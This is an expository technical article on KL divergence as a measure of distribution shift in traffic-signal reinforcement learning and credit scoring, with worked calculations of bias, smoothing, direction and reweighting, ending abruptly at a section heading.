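# KL divergence between training and test inputs as a measure of distribution shift, and how well it predicts policy performance

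## Learned policies, their inputs and distribution shift

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers increasingly use machine learning to produce policies. An algorithm adjusts a policy until it does well in one set of situations, and people then use it in others. Distribution shift occurs when the situations in use come in different proportions from those in training, or include some that training never contained. It often reduces performance. One way to measure the shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Because computing it requires only the two distributions, comparing training and test inputs this way could give an early warning of how much performance a policy will lose. Whether that works depends a good deal on what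 counts as an input and how performance loss is defined.

### A controller for one junction

Researchers have tried KL divergence directly on traffic signals, for example. At a junction where four roads meet, vehicles from each road can go straight on or turn left, which gives eight traffic movements, not counting right turns. *iLLM-TSC* (2024), a paper on learned signal control, omits right turns on the assumption that drivers may always turn right. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) omits them because right-turning traffic shares a green light with the traffic going straight on.

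In the simplest version, the controller gives one of the eight movements a green light. Real signals usually release several movements at once, provided their paths don't conflict, and engineers call such a set a phase. The controller in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) also has eight options, but each releases a compatible pair of movements.

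Their controller observes the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current greens have lasted. The policy turns these numbers into a choice. After each choice, the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. Their reward is the negative of the summed delay of all vehicles on the approaches, with each delay divided by 300 seconds. *CROSS* (2026), another learned controller, uses the negative of the total queue length, so the best possible reward is zero in both cases.

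The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1 (Kwesiga and colleagues set it to 0.99). With γ = 0.9 and three rewards of −3, −2 and −1, the return is −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61. Vehicles arrive at random, so a policy's return varies between runs, and its performance is measured by the average return over many runs. Traffic researchers tend to report a closely related measure, average travel time or delay in seconds, where lower is better.

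Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The algorithm runs the junction in a simulator, tries different choices of which movement gets the green, and shifts the policy towards those that led to higher returns. In the version that Taschin and colleagues describe, a neural network estimates, for each observation and choice, the return if the controller makes that choice and acts optimally afterwards. After every step, the algorithm compares this estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best choice at the next observation, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The policy is to make the choice with the highest estimate. Kwesiga and colleagues adjust the policy directly and limit how much one update can change it. Each of their training episodes simulated an hour of traffic. The average reward settled before about 500 episodes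 with one pattern of demand, and after about 1,250 with three.

In both versions, the corrections come only from observations seen during training. If the eastbound left turn was nearly always empty, hardly any updates involved a long queue there, so the network's response to one is extrapolation.

### What counts as an input

An input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. At a junction, "an input" can sensibly be defined in more than one way, and the definitions give quite different distributions.

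The smallest is a single observation, which is closest to what the network receives but awkward to work with. The junction in Kwesiga and colleagues' simulations has ten approach lanes and eight signal phases, so an observation is a list of 18 numbers, and most of the possible lists come up rarely if ever. The distribution also depends on the policy as well as on the drivers. A controller that neglects left turns produces long left-turn queues and then has to deal with them. Recording the test distribution of observations therefore requires running the policy under test conditions, which one was hoping to avoid.

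A better unit is a whole episode, here an hour of traffic written as a list of each vehicle's arrival time and movement. The controller doesn't affect this list as long as drivers don't change their routes in response to the signals. There are too many possible hours to tabulate, so the list has to be summarized. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (Taschin and Tonguz, 2025) counts the vehicles in each movement in five-minute intervals, which gives 96 counts for eight movements over one hour.

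Taschin and colleagues reduce a scenario further, to eight proportions, each movement's share of all vehicles. At a junction in Orem, Utah, their morning-peak data contain 1,236 vehicles, of which 476 (39%) made the sixth movement and 65 (5%) made the eighth. In the evening peak, the same two movements had 358 (18%) and 489 (25%) of 1,973 vehicles. The eight shares add up to 1, so they form a categorical distribution, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is simple to calculate. But the shares give the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle makes a given movement, which is different from the distribution of what the controller observes from moment to moment. They also don't reflect the 60% increase in traffic from morning to evening or the timing of arrivals.

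Outside traffic research, *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "context" for facts at this level. Context, such as the friction of the ground under a simulated robot, stays fixed during an episode or changes slowly, while observations change at every step.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. For a classifier, y is the correct label. For a signal controller, y is roughly what the traffic does next, given the observation and the controller's choice. For example, if a new supermarket draws more drivers into the eastbound left turn, queues of twelve that were rare in training become common there, but they still clear as they did before.

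Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Suppose roadworks upstream make vehicles arrive in tight bunches, and the detectors report four waiting vehicles. The same reading occurred often in training, where a lull followed, but now twenty more vehicles are right behind those four. Taschin and colleagues describe concept shift at junctions as the same momentary observation being followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes.

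The distinction between the two depends on what the controller observes. If it also had detectors further up the road, the bunch would be an unfamiliar observation but its consequences would be ordinary, so the roadworks would count as covariate shift. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) make the general point that a change in the distribution of unrecorded factors alters the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome.

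For average loss, the two contributions add up exactly. Write Z₀(x) for the average loss at input x under the training relation, Z₁(x) for the same under the test relation, and E₀ and E₁ for averages over training and test conditions. Then, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets it out,

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

with covariate shift in the bracket and concept shift in the last term. Some invented numbers: a controller averages 20 seconds of delay in light moments and 60 in heavy ones, and training was 80% light, for an average of 28 seconds. Test conditions are half and half, which gives 40. If heavy moments have also become worse, at 70 seconds, the average is 45. Of the 17 extra seconds, 12 come from covariate shift and 5 from concept shift.

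A divergence between inputs bears only on the 12, and even those depend on the 20 and the 60, which are properties of the policy and don't enter the divergence. On how large the other part tends to be, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found concept shift to be the main contributor to performance loss across a wide range of real examples. That evidence concerns prediction models, so it carries over to controllers only loosely, but it's a reason not to assume that changes in the inputs explain all of the loss.

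### Why people want a number before the trial

Running a policy in new conditions shows how well it performs there, but this can be prohibitively costly, as *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and dangerous when the policy recommends medication. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) adds that a controlled experiment is sometimes unethical. Testing a bad policy at a road junction delays the people queuing there.

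Sometimes even a trial can't show how well a model performs, because the outcomes come late or never. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where the defaults being predicted lie in the future. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital whose scanner protocol differs from the one in the training data, and which may have no expert annotations to check the model against. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes the problem of selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. For example, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan.

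Inputs are easier to obtain. Taschin and Tonguz point out that cameras, radars and induction loops often already collect traffic counts at signalised junctions. Operators would also like a warning about which atypical traffic could cause problems. Sayin and Ahmed (2025) write in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* that designers typically optimise learned controllers for average performance under a few nominal demand patterns, which can lead to poor behaviour in atypical traffic.

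The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists KL divergence as a way to monitor changes between training and deployment data. This monitoring only has to detect a change in the inputs. The claim that KL divergence predicts performance is stronger, and people use "predicting performance" to mean several different things.

### Ranking, forecasting and bounding

The weakest claim is that a policy does worse in test conditions with a larger divergence. Kwesiga and colleagues, who used a different measure of dissimilarity, trained a controller on a single demand pattern. It did substantially better on a pattern at distance 0.216 from the training pattern than on one at distance 0.603. This matches the claimed order, but two points are not enough to predict the delay in seconds at a distance of 0.4.

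Forecasting a policy's loss requires converting divergence into seconds. Taschin and Tonguz fit straight lines of travel time against distance and report R², the fraction of the variation in travel time that the line accounts for. A measure can rank losses correctly and still forecast them poorly. If divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 go with losses of 1, 2 and 40 seconds, the ranking is perfect, but the best straight line predicts about 14 seconds for the middle loss instead of 2. The line is also specific to the policy and junction that supplied the data, and fitting it requires running tests.

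A bound is a guarantee that the loss won't exceed some figure. Amoukou and colleagues restate a standard bound in which the change in error, for any model in a given class, is at most a discrepancy between the two input distributions plus a second term. The discrepancy is the largest change that the shift could cause in how much any two models in the class disagree. The second term is small if some model in the class does well under both distributions. In one of their examples, the first distribution puts half its weight on −2 and half on +2, and the second does the same with −1 and +1. The means are equal, but the discrepancy for simple threshold rules is 1. Error is always between 0 and 1, so the bound excludes nothing. Bounds also don't necessarily rank conditions, because a condition with a loose bound may turn out to be harmless.

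How well KL divergence must predict performance depends on the decision. A ranking is enough to choose which of ten junctions to test first, but switching the policy on without any test requires a forecast with a known margin of error or a bound tight enough to act on.

### Loss compared with what?

Suppose a controller averages 30 seconds of delay per vehicle in its training conditions and 55 seconds at a busier junction, a performance drop of 25 seconds. A busier junction slows every controller, and a new one trained on the busy traffic might still average 52 seconds. The gap to a retrained policy is then only 3 seconds, and the other 22 are due to heavier traffic.

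Another junction has the original number of vehicles, but its main flow runs east-west instead of north-south. The old controller averages 42 seconds there and a fresh one 30. The drop and the gap are both 12 seconds. The old controller does worse at the busy junction if measured by the drop, but much worse at the rotated one if measured by the gap.

The busy case is realistic. Kwesiga and colleagues observe that when demand substantially exceeds capacity, learned and conventional vehicle-actuated controllers both behave much like fixed timers, because most phases run to their maximum green time. Delays under such demand can be very long, but the choice of policy hardly affects them.

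Often only one of the two quantities is available. In Cai and colleagues' main example, a model that predicts employment falls from 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61% in Maryland. They suppose that there are enough Maryland records to measure this nine-point drop but too few to train a replacement, so the gap is unknown. Part of the drop might occur because Maryland has more people from groups whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia.

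Benjamins and colleagues define an optimality gap as the best achievable return minus the policy's return, averaged over the test contexts. The best achievable return is seldom known, so they substitute the return of an agent trained for each context. They warn that this agent may fall short of the best, which would make the measured gap too small and could even make it negative. Taschin and colleagues likewise compare against a controller trained for the test scenario. Taschin and Tonguz instead look at travel time in the test scenario. For any one controller, this differs from the performance drop only by a constant.

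KL divergence can more plausibly track a policy's gap to the best possible policy than its drop in performance from training to test. When a controller moves from a busy junction to a quiet one, delays fall, so the drop is negative. The divergence is never negative, whichever way the traffic changes, and neither is the gap. However, the gap is harder to measure because it requires a second round of training for every test condition.

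## Computing KL divergence between two categorical distributions

For two categorical distributions P and Q over the same K categories, the KL divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all categories x. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A category with zero probability under P contributes zero. If a category has nonzero probability under P but zero probability under Q, the divergence is infinite.

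### Average excess surprise

If someone gives an event probability q, their surprise when it happens is ln(1/q), which is zero if they were certain of it and grows as q shrinks. At the junction in Orem, 25% of evening vehicles make the eighth movement. Each of these vehicles gives a surprise of 1.395 nats to someone who knows the evening shares, and 2.945 nats, or 1.55 more, to someone who expects the morning pattern, where the share is 5%. For movements that are more common in the morning, the person expecting the morning pattern is less surprised. D(P ‖ Q) is the average extra surprise, over draws from P, of someone who expects Q rather than P.

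van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, put this in terms of prediction. If a forecaster's penalty is the surprise of whatever happens, the KL divergence is the forecaster's average penalty minus the average penalty of someone who knows the true probabilities.

Kullback and Leibler introduced KL divergence in *On information and sufficiency* (1951) as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they were working on statistical discrimination, or deciding which of two populations some data came from. In that setting, ln [P(i)/Q(i)] is the evidence for P over Q from one observation of category i, and D(P ‖ Q) is the average evidence per observation when the data come from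 P.

Single terms in the sum can be negative, but the total can't. The proof in IISc's *Properties of measures of information*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to x = Q(i)/P(i) and averaging over P gives

−D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln [Q(i)/P(i)] ≤ Σ P(i) [Q(i)/P(i) − 1] = Σ Q(i) − Σ P(i) ≤ 0.

The sums run over the categories that occur under P, so the P(i) add up to 1 and the Q(i) to at most 1. Equality requires every ratio to be 1, so the divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same.

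The divergence has no upper limit, because Q(i) can be arbitrarily small. If every vehicle under P makes the same movement and Q is spread evenly over eight movements, the divergence is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. When P and Q are close, the divergence is approximately ½ Σ [P(i) − Q(i)]² / Q(i), so doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the divergence.

### Morning and evening at one junction

Taschin and colleagues give the number of vehicles in each movement at the Orem junction for the morning peak (8–9 AM) and the evening peak (5–6 PM). We calculated the KL divergence ourselves from their counts, which are shown in the table.

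| Movement | AM vehicles (share) | PM vehicles (share) | ln (AM share / PM share) | Term in D(AM ‖ PM) | Term in D(PM ‖ AM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (3.64%) | 93 (4.71%) | −0.258 | −0.0094 | 0.0122 |
| 2 | 218 (17.64%) | 304 (15.41%) | 0.135 | 0.0238 | −0.0208 |
| 3 | 58 (4.69%) | 87 (4.41%) | 0.062 | 0.0029 | −0.0027 |
| 4 | 290 (23.46%) | 446 (22.61%) | 0.037 | 0.0087 | −0.0084 |
| 5 | 30 (2.43%) | 89 (4.51%) | −0.620 | −0.0150 | 0.0280 |
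| 6 | 476 (38.51%) | 358 (18.15%) | 0.753 | 0.2898 | −0.1366 |
| 7 | 54 (4.37%) | 107 (5.42%) | −0.216 | −0.0094 | 0.0117 |
| 8 | 65 (5.26%) | 489 (24.78%) | −1.550 | −0.0815 | 0.3842 |
| Total | 1,236 | 1,973 | | 0.2099 | 0.2676 |

So D(AM ‖ PM) is about 0.210 nats (0.303 bits) and D(PM ‖ AM) is about 0.268. They differ because they weight the same logarithms by different shares. The sixth movement dominates when the weights are the morning shares, and the eighth when they are the evening shares. For a controller trained on the morning and tested on the evening, D(train ‖ test) is 0.210. This is the direction that Taschin and colleagues use. (Their paper also reports a divergence of 0.209, but that compares a synthetic scenario with their average training traffic. The similarity is a coincidence.)

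Twenty morning vehicles supply 4.2 nats of evidence on average, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 67 to 1 that the vehicles came from the morning pattern, assuming they choose their movements independently. A divergence of 0.2 is therefore easy to detect from a few minutes of traffic, but it may not matter to a controller.

### The chain rule

KL divergence can also compare inputs and outcomes together. Let x be an input and y an outcome. The probability of the pair is P(x) P(y | x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

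ln [P(x, y) / Q(x, y)] = ln [P(x) / Q(x)] + ln [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)].

Averaging over pairs drawn from P gives the chain rule:

D(joint) = D(inputs) + Σ P(x) D(outcomes given x).

If P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution, the input term measures covariate shift and the outcome term measures concept shift. In the earlier example, 80% of moments are light in training and 50% in testing, so the input term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. Suppose also that queues clear within one green in 60% of heavy moments in training but 50% in testing, with no change in light moments. The divergence between the heavy-moment outcomes is 0.020 nats. Heavy moments make up a fifth of training, so the outcome term is 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.004 nats, and the total divergence is 0.197 nats.

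Now suppose only 5% of heavy queues clear in testing. The outcome term rises to 0.229 nats, but the input term stays at 0.193. The input divergence is a lower bound on the joint divergence and doesn't show how much larger the joint divergence is.

The chain rule also shows why a reported divergence needs to specify what counts as one input. For independent draws, the divergences add. If an hour's traffic is 1,236 independently drawn vehicles, the divergence of the morning shares from the evening shares is 0.210 nats per vehicle and 1,236 × 0.210, or about 259 nats, per hour. Figures of 0.2 from one study and 200 from another may therefore describe similar shifts.

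### Merging categories

Suppose we group the movements into two categories, 1–4 and 5–8. The morning shares are then 49.4% and 50.6%, the evening shares are 47.1% and 52.9%, and the divergence falls from 0.210 nats to 0.001. Movement 6's share dropped by 20 percentage points and movement 8's rose by 20, but these changes cancel because both movements are in the same category.

Merging can never raise the divergence. To see why, apply the chain rule with x as the group and y as the movement within the group. The joint divergence is then the original one, over all eight movements:

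0.210 = 0.001 + 0.494 × 0.005 + 0.506 × 0.408.

The first number on the right is the divergence between groups. The others are the divergences within each group, weighted by the group's share of morning traffic. Merging discards these within-group terms, which are never negative.

Merging categories leaves the KL divergence unchanged if P(i)/Q(i) is the same for all of them. Movements 2, 3 and 4 have similar ratios (1.14, 1.06 and 1.04), so merging them lowers the divergence by only 0.0005 nats. The number of categories therefore matters less than whether the merged ones changed in the same proportion.

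This result is a special case of the data processing inequality. Processing every observation from P and Q in the same way cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions. This holds even if the processing is partly random, as IISc's notes prove. For example, a detector that sometimes mistakes a left turn for a straight movement can reduce the measured divergence but not increase it, provided its error rates are the same in both periods. A low measured divergence may therefore be due to coarse or noisy recording, even if the traffic has changed a lot.

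### Estimating the divergence from samples

The usual "plug-in" estimate puts observed shares into the formula as if they were true probabilities. It tends to be too high because two samples from the same distribution will differ by chance, which makes the estimate positive, and no negative estimates can offset this.

If the reference distribution Q is known and the other shares P̂ come from n observations of P, the average estimate is

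E[D(P̂ ‖ Q)] = D(P ‖ Q) + E[D(P̂ ‖ P)].

The excess is thus the average divergence of the observed shares from the true ones, whatever Q is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives its size from the approximation for small differences, ½ Σ [P̂(i) − P(i)]² / P(i). The observed share of category i has variance P(i)[1 − P(i)]/n, so the average is

½ Σ [1 − P(i)] / n = (K − 1) / (2n).

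For 8 categories and 1,236 vehicles, this is 0.003 nats, which is negligible next to the divergence of 0.210 between the two peaks. For 100 categories it is 0.04, about a fifth of that divergence. Taschin and Tonguz's histograms are nearly this fine, with 96 counts. If Q also comes from a sample and the underlying distributions are the same, noise in Q adds about (K − 1)/(2m) for m observations. With 1,973 evening vehicles, the total for eight categories is still below 0.005.

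*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that the average excess is at most (K − 1)/n for any sample size. If all K categories have positive probability, 2n times D(P̂ ‖ P) approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom as n grows. For 100 categories and 1,236 vehicles, this gives an average excess of 0.040 nats with a standard deviation of about 0.006 nats, so the excess is fairly predictable and it makes sense to subtract it.

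Subtracting (K − 1)/(2n) is a version of the Miller–Madow correction, originally used for entropy. It works only with enough data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied this and three other corrections to an information measure that, like KL divergence, can't be negative. When the table had few cells relative to the amount of data, Miller–Madow changed the estimate by 0.114 bits on average, less than the 0.148 bits by which results varied between runs. When the table had many cells relative to the data, the average correction grew to 3.7 bits, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.2 bits. The other corrections also failed there, but their errors were harder to notice because they didn't produce impossible values.

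Correcting the upward bias doesn't remove the uncertainty in a single estimate. For the two peaks in Orem, a standard large-sample approximation gives D(AM ‖ PM) a standard error of about 0.02 nats, several times the bias. Even this approximation treats vehicles as independent draws, although some travel in groups and traffic varies from one Tuesday to the next. The divergence between several ordinary mornings would be a better guide to what counts as unusual.

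### Empty categories and smoothing

The plug-in estimate is infinite if a category that occurred under P has an observed share of zero under Q. This can easily happen by chance, even when the true divergence is small. For example, if one vehicle in 500 makes a particular movement, there is about an 8% probability that a sample of 1,236 vehicles will not include it.

The common remedy is to add an imaginary number of observations, γ, to every category, so that the estimated share becomes

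(nᵢ + γ) / (n + Kγ).

Here nᵢ is the number of real observations in category i. With γ = 1 this is the Laplace estimator, and with γ = ½ it is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Adding 1 to each of the real evening counts changes D(AM ‖ PM) by less than 0.001 nats. But if the evening sample had contained no vehicles in the fifth movement, and so 1,884 in total, that movement would contribute 0.093 nats with γ = 1, 0.110 with γ = ½ and 0.205 with γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.01, a movement that only 2.4% of morning vehicles make adds about as much as the whole divergence in the original data. Software that replaces zeros with a tiny constant makes this choice for the user, often without notifying them.

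Van der Hoeven and colleagues review results that favor particular values of γ for estimating a distribution, with error measured by the divergence of the true distribution from the estimate. When n is large, no method can guarantee an average error much below (K − 1)/(2n) for every distribution. The Laplace estimator, which sets γ to 1, has an average error of at most twice that. For a small error with probability at least 1 − δ, concurrent work by Mourtada achieves the best possible rate by setting γ to the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/K, which is also 1 for eight categories and 95% confidence. These results concern how well the smoothed shares match the true distribution, and don't make the divergence between two samples accurate.

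Estimating the divergence from samples is harder than computing it from known probabilities, and has no general solution without further assumptions. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that for any sample sizes, every estimator has an unbounded worst-case error, even with two categories. For example, suppose P gives each category a probability of one half, and Q gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The divergence is 6.2 nats, but it rises to 9.7 nats if that probability is one in a billion. In either case, a sample of 10,000 draws from Q will almost certainly contain no instance of the rare category, so no estimator can reliably distinguish the two cases from that sample.

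Estimation becomes possible if P(i)/Q(i) never exceeds some limit f. Bu and colleagues show that plug-in estimation with a smoothed Q then works when the sample from P is much larger than K and the sample from Q is much larger than K × f. (The sample from P must also be much larger than the square of ln f, which rarely matters in practice.) A more elaborate estimator reduces both requirements by a factor of about ln K, and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) obtains the same rates. In the junction example, the largest ratio of a morning share to an evening share is 2.1, so K × f is only 17, far below the 1,973 evening vehicles in the sample. With 96 categories and a limit of 5, K × f would be 480, and the same sample would no longer be much larger. Because these results leave the constants unspecified, they are more useful for ruling out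 samples that are far too small than for confirming that a sample is large enough.

### Binning continuous inputs

Continuous inputs, such as a queue's length in metres or a vehicle's speed, have no natural categories. The simplest approach is to divide the input's range into bins, count the training and test observations in each, and apply the categorical formula. Both datasets must use the same bins. The bins can have equal widths or contain equal shares of the training observations, which at least prevents empty bins in the training data.

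Because of the merging property, coarse bins can hide a shift. Suppose training speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 40 km/h, while test speeds are spread evenly over 10–20 and 30–40 km/h. Two bins, split at 20 km/h, give a divergence of zero. With four bins of equal width, D(test ‖ train) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and D(train ‖ test) is infinite because two of the bins contain no test speeds. Splitting bins can't lower the plug-in estimate, and every extra bin adds noise. A divergence reported without its bins is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing two divergences requires the same bins and preferably similar sample sizes.

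Bu and colleagues mention estimators that avoid fixed bins by adapting the partition to the data, using the distances to nearby observations, or estimating the density ratio directly. These all rely on the density being smooth, so that neighbouring observations are informative about one another. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means, with the difference measured in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats.

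Binning also works poorly with many inputs. Dividing each of the 18 numbers that Kwesiga and colleagues' controller receives into five bins would give about 3.8 trillion combinations. Comparing the numbers one at a time is feasible, but it misses changes in how they occur together. For example, if two lanes used to fill up at the same time and now alternate, each lane's own distribution can stay unchanged.

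### The population stability index

Banks have monitored input distributions for decades, mostly with a symmetric relative of KL divergence. A scorecard is a model that estimates from an applicant's attributes whether they will default on a loan. Until the defaults are known, banks check whether current applicants resemble those on whom they built the scorecard. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure for this:

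PSI = Σ [P(i) − Q(i)] ln [P(i) / Q(i)].

Multiplying out the bracket gives D(P ‖ Q) + D(Q ‖ P). Harold Jeffreys had used this sum by 1948, and Kullback and Leibler used "divergence" to mean the sum, not either direction alone. The index for the two peaks in Orem is 0.477, of which the eighth movement contributes 0.303 and the sixth 0.153.

Practitioners customarily take an index below 0.1 to mean no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. These thresholds come from Lewis, whose 1994 work on credit scoring is also the earliest known account of the index. Lewis didn't derive them from a statistical test. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that people use them without reference to their rates of false alarms (Type I errors) or missed changes (Type II errors).

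Those rates depend heavily on the amount of data. If the distribution hasn't changed, the index averages about (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for K categories and samples of size n and m. For the junction counts, this average is 0.009, and the index would exceed 0.019 by chance only about 5% of the time, so it would very rarely exceed the threshold of 0.1. With ten categories and 100 observations in each sample, the average without any change is 0.18. More than 80% of these comparisons would exceed 0.1, and nearly a fifth would exceed 0.25.

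du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple way to obtain a suitable threshold by simulation. Treat the original shares as fixed, draw many artificial samples of the current size from them, and calculate the index for each. The value that only 5% of the artificial samples exceed is the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The same procedure works for KL divergence in either direction. An empty category still makes the index infinite, whichever sample it is missing from. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* offers a numerically stable version for such cases.

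With very large samples, by contrast, even trivial changes become statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues describe 100,000 clients whose split between men and women moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few people would call the population unstable. The PSI for this change is 0.0001. Lewis's fixed thresholds have an advantage when data are plentiful, because they at least reflect the size of the shift.

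But nobody calibrated the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds against a loss of performance. Du Pisanie and colleagues explicitly do not examine how a detected change affects the estimated default probabilities. In one of their simulated examples, the distributions of two attributes change in ways that offset each other, so the overall default probability stays largely the same.

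## Why the direction of the divergence matters

D(test ‖ train) averages the logarithm of the density ratio (an input's test probability divided by its training probability) over test inputs. D(train ‖ test) averages the logarithm of the inverse ratio over training inputs. An input therefore adds a lot to D(test ‖ train) only if it is common in testing and was rare in training, and to D(train ‖ test) only if it was common in training and is rare in testing.

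Suppose long left-turn queues make up 1% of moments in training and 20% in testing for one controller, and the shares are reversed for a second. D(test ‖ train) is 0.43 nats for the first controller and 0.18 for the second, while D(train ‖ test) gives the same two values swapped. The first controller often faces queues it had little practice with, whereas the second had plenty of practice with queues it now rarely faces. Using D(train ‖ test) to decide which controller to check first would therefore probably pick the wrong one.

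When a training input becomes rare, this seldom harms the policy, but it can leave the policy worse than a retrained one. For example, a small neural network may have learned a compromise that serves left turns at the expense of through traffic. If the left turns disappear, delays won't necessarily rise, but a controller retrained without them would do better.

### A category that training never contained

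Now suppose 10% of test inputs belong to a category that never occurred in training, and the other 90% fall into the old categories in the old proportions. Each old category's test probability is 0.9 times its training probability, so every logarithm in D(train ‖ test) equals ln(1/0.9), and

D(train ‖ test) = −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats.

The new category contributes nothing to D(train ‖ test) because its weight there is its training probability, which is zero. In D(test ‖ train), its weight is 0.1 and its density ratio is infinite, so the divergence is infinite.

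The 0.105 nats come entirely from the old categories, whose shares fell slightly when the new ones were added. That is half the divergence of 0.210 between the morning and evening peaks in Orem, where all eight movements occur in both periods. Unseen inputs would have to make up 19% of the total to produce the same divergence as in Orem.

The infinite value has a different fault, which is that it would be just as infinite if only one test input in a million were new. Smoothing makes it finite. If the new category gets a small training probability q and the others shrink to make room,

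D(test ‖ train) = 0.1 ln(0.1/q) + 0.9 ln[0.9/(1 − q)].

D(test ‖ train) is 0.37 nats when q = 0.001 and about 1.06 when q = 0.000001. Each further tenfold decrease in q adds 0.23 nats, without limit. Over the same range, D(train ‖ test) rises only from 0.100 to 0.105.

The Laplace estimator ties q to the size of the training sample, which removes the free choice but makes the divergence depend on sample size. With eight categories and 1,236 training vehicles, D(test ‖ train) is about 0.39. With a hundred times as many vehicles in the same proportions, it is about 0.85. This is partly reasonable, because absence from a larger sample is stronger evidence that a category is rare, but two studies of the same shift would report very different values if their training samples differed this much in size.

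It seems cleaner to report both the share of test inputs in unseen categories and D(test ‖ train) among the remaining inputs. In this example they are 10% and zero.

### The direction in the traffic studies

Taschin and colleagues compute D(train ‖ test), following an earlier tutorial by two of the same researchers, and give no reason for the direction. They call the divergence the "KL Distance", although a distance is normally the same in both directions and KL divergence generally is not.

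The main advantage of their choice of direction is that the divergence stays finite when test traffic includes movements absent from training. Plotting travel time against divergence requires a finite value for every scenario. But this direction can also miss the most when test traffic includes such movements, as the example of the unseen category showed.

D(train ‖ test) can also be infinite for harmless reasons. If roadworks close a turning lane, a movement that occurred in training has a test probability of zero, but the controller just has one fewer movement to handle. Small test samples can cause the same problem by chance. Training data are usually more plentiful, particularly when they come from a simulator, so accidental zeros affect D(test ‖ train) less often.

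The direction makes little difference for the real traffic that Taschin and colleagues used. Every movement occurs in each of their morning, midday and evening counts from Orem. Whichever period supplies the training data, the same one of the other two is further away in both directions. For a controller trained at midday, the divergence for the evening is 0.08 nats in either direction. For the morning, D(train ‖ test) is 0.20 nats and D(test ‖ train) is 0.16 nats.

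### Reweighting training data

D(test ‖ train) has a practical meaning that the other direction lacks. Under covariate shift, training data can stand in for test data if each training input counts in proportion to its density ratio:

Σ test(x) loss(x) = Σ train(x) × [test(x)/train(x)] × loss(x).

Statisticians use the term importance sampling for reweighting training data under covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) attributes this strategy to Shimodaira's work from 2000.

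In the earlier example, light moments (20 seconds of delay) made up 80% of training and half of testing, and heavy moments (60 seconds) made up the rest. Each light moment gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each heavy one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 20 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 60 = 40 seconds, which matches the test average without requiring a test run. If the delay in heavy moments also rises to 70 seconds in testing, the true average is 45 seconds but the estimate is still 40, because reweighting doesn't account for concept shift.

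Reweighting also fails for unseen categories. If 10% of test inputs are in a new category, every training input gets a weight of 0.9. If the controller's delay averages 30 seconds on the old categories, the reweighted estimate is 27 seconds. The true average is 27 seconds plus a tenth of the average delay in the new category. That delay cannot be estimated from any amount of training data, which is why an infinite D(test ‖ train) is appropriate here.

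### How many samples reweighting takes

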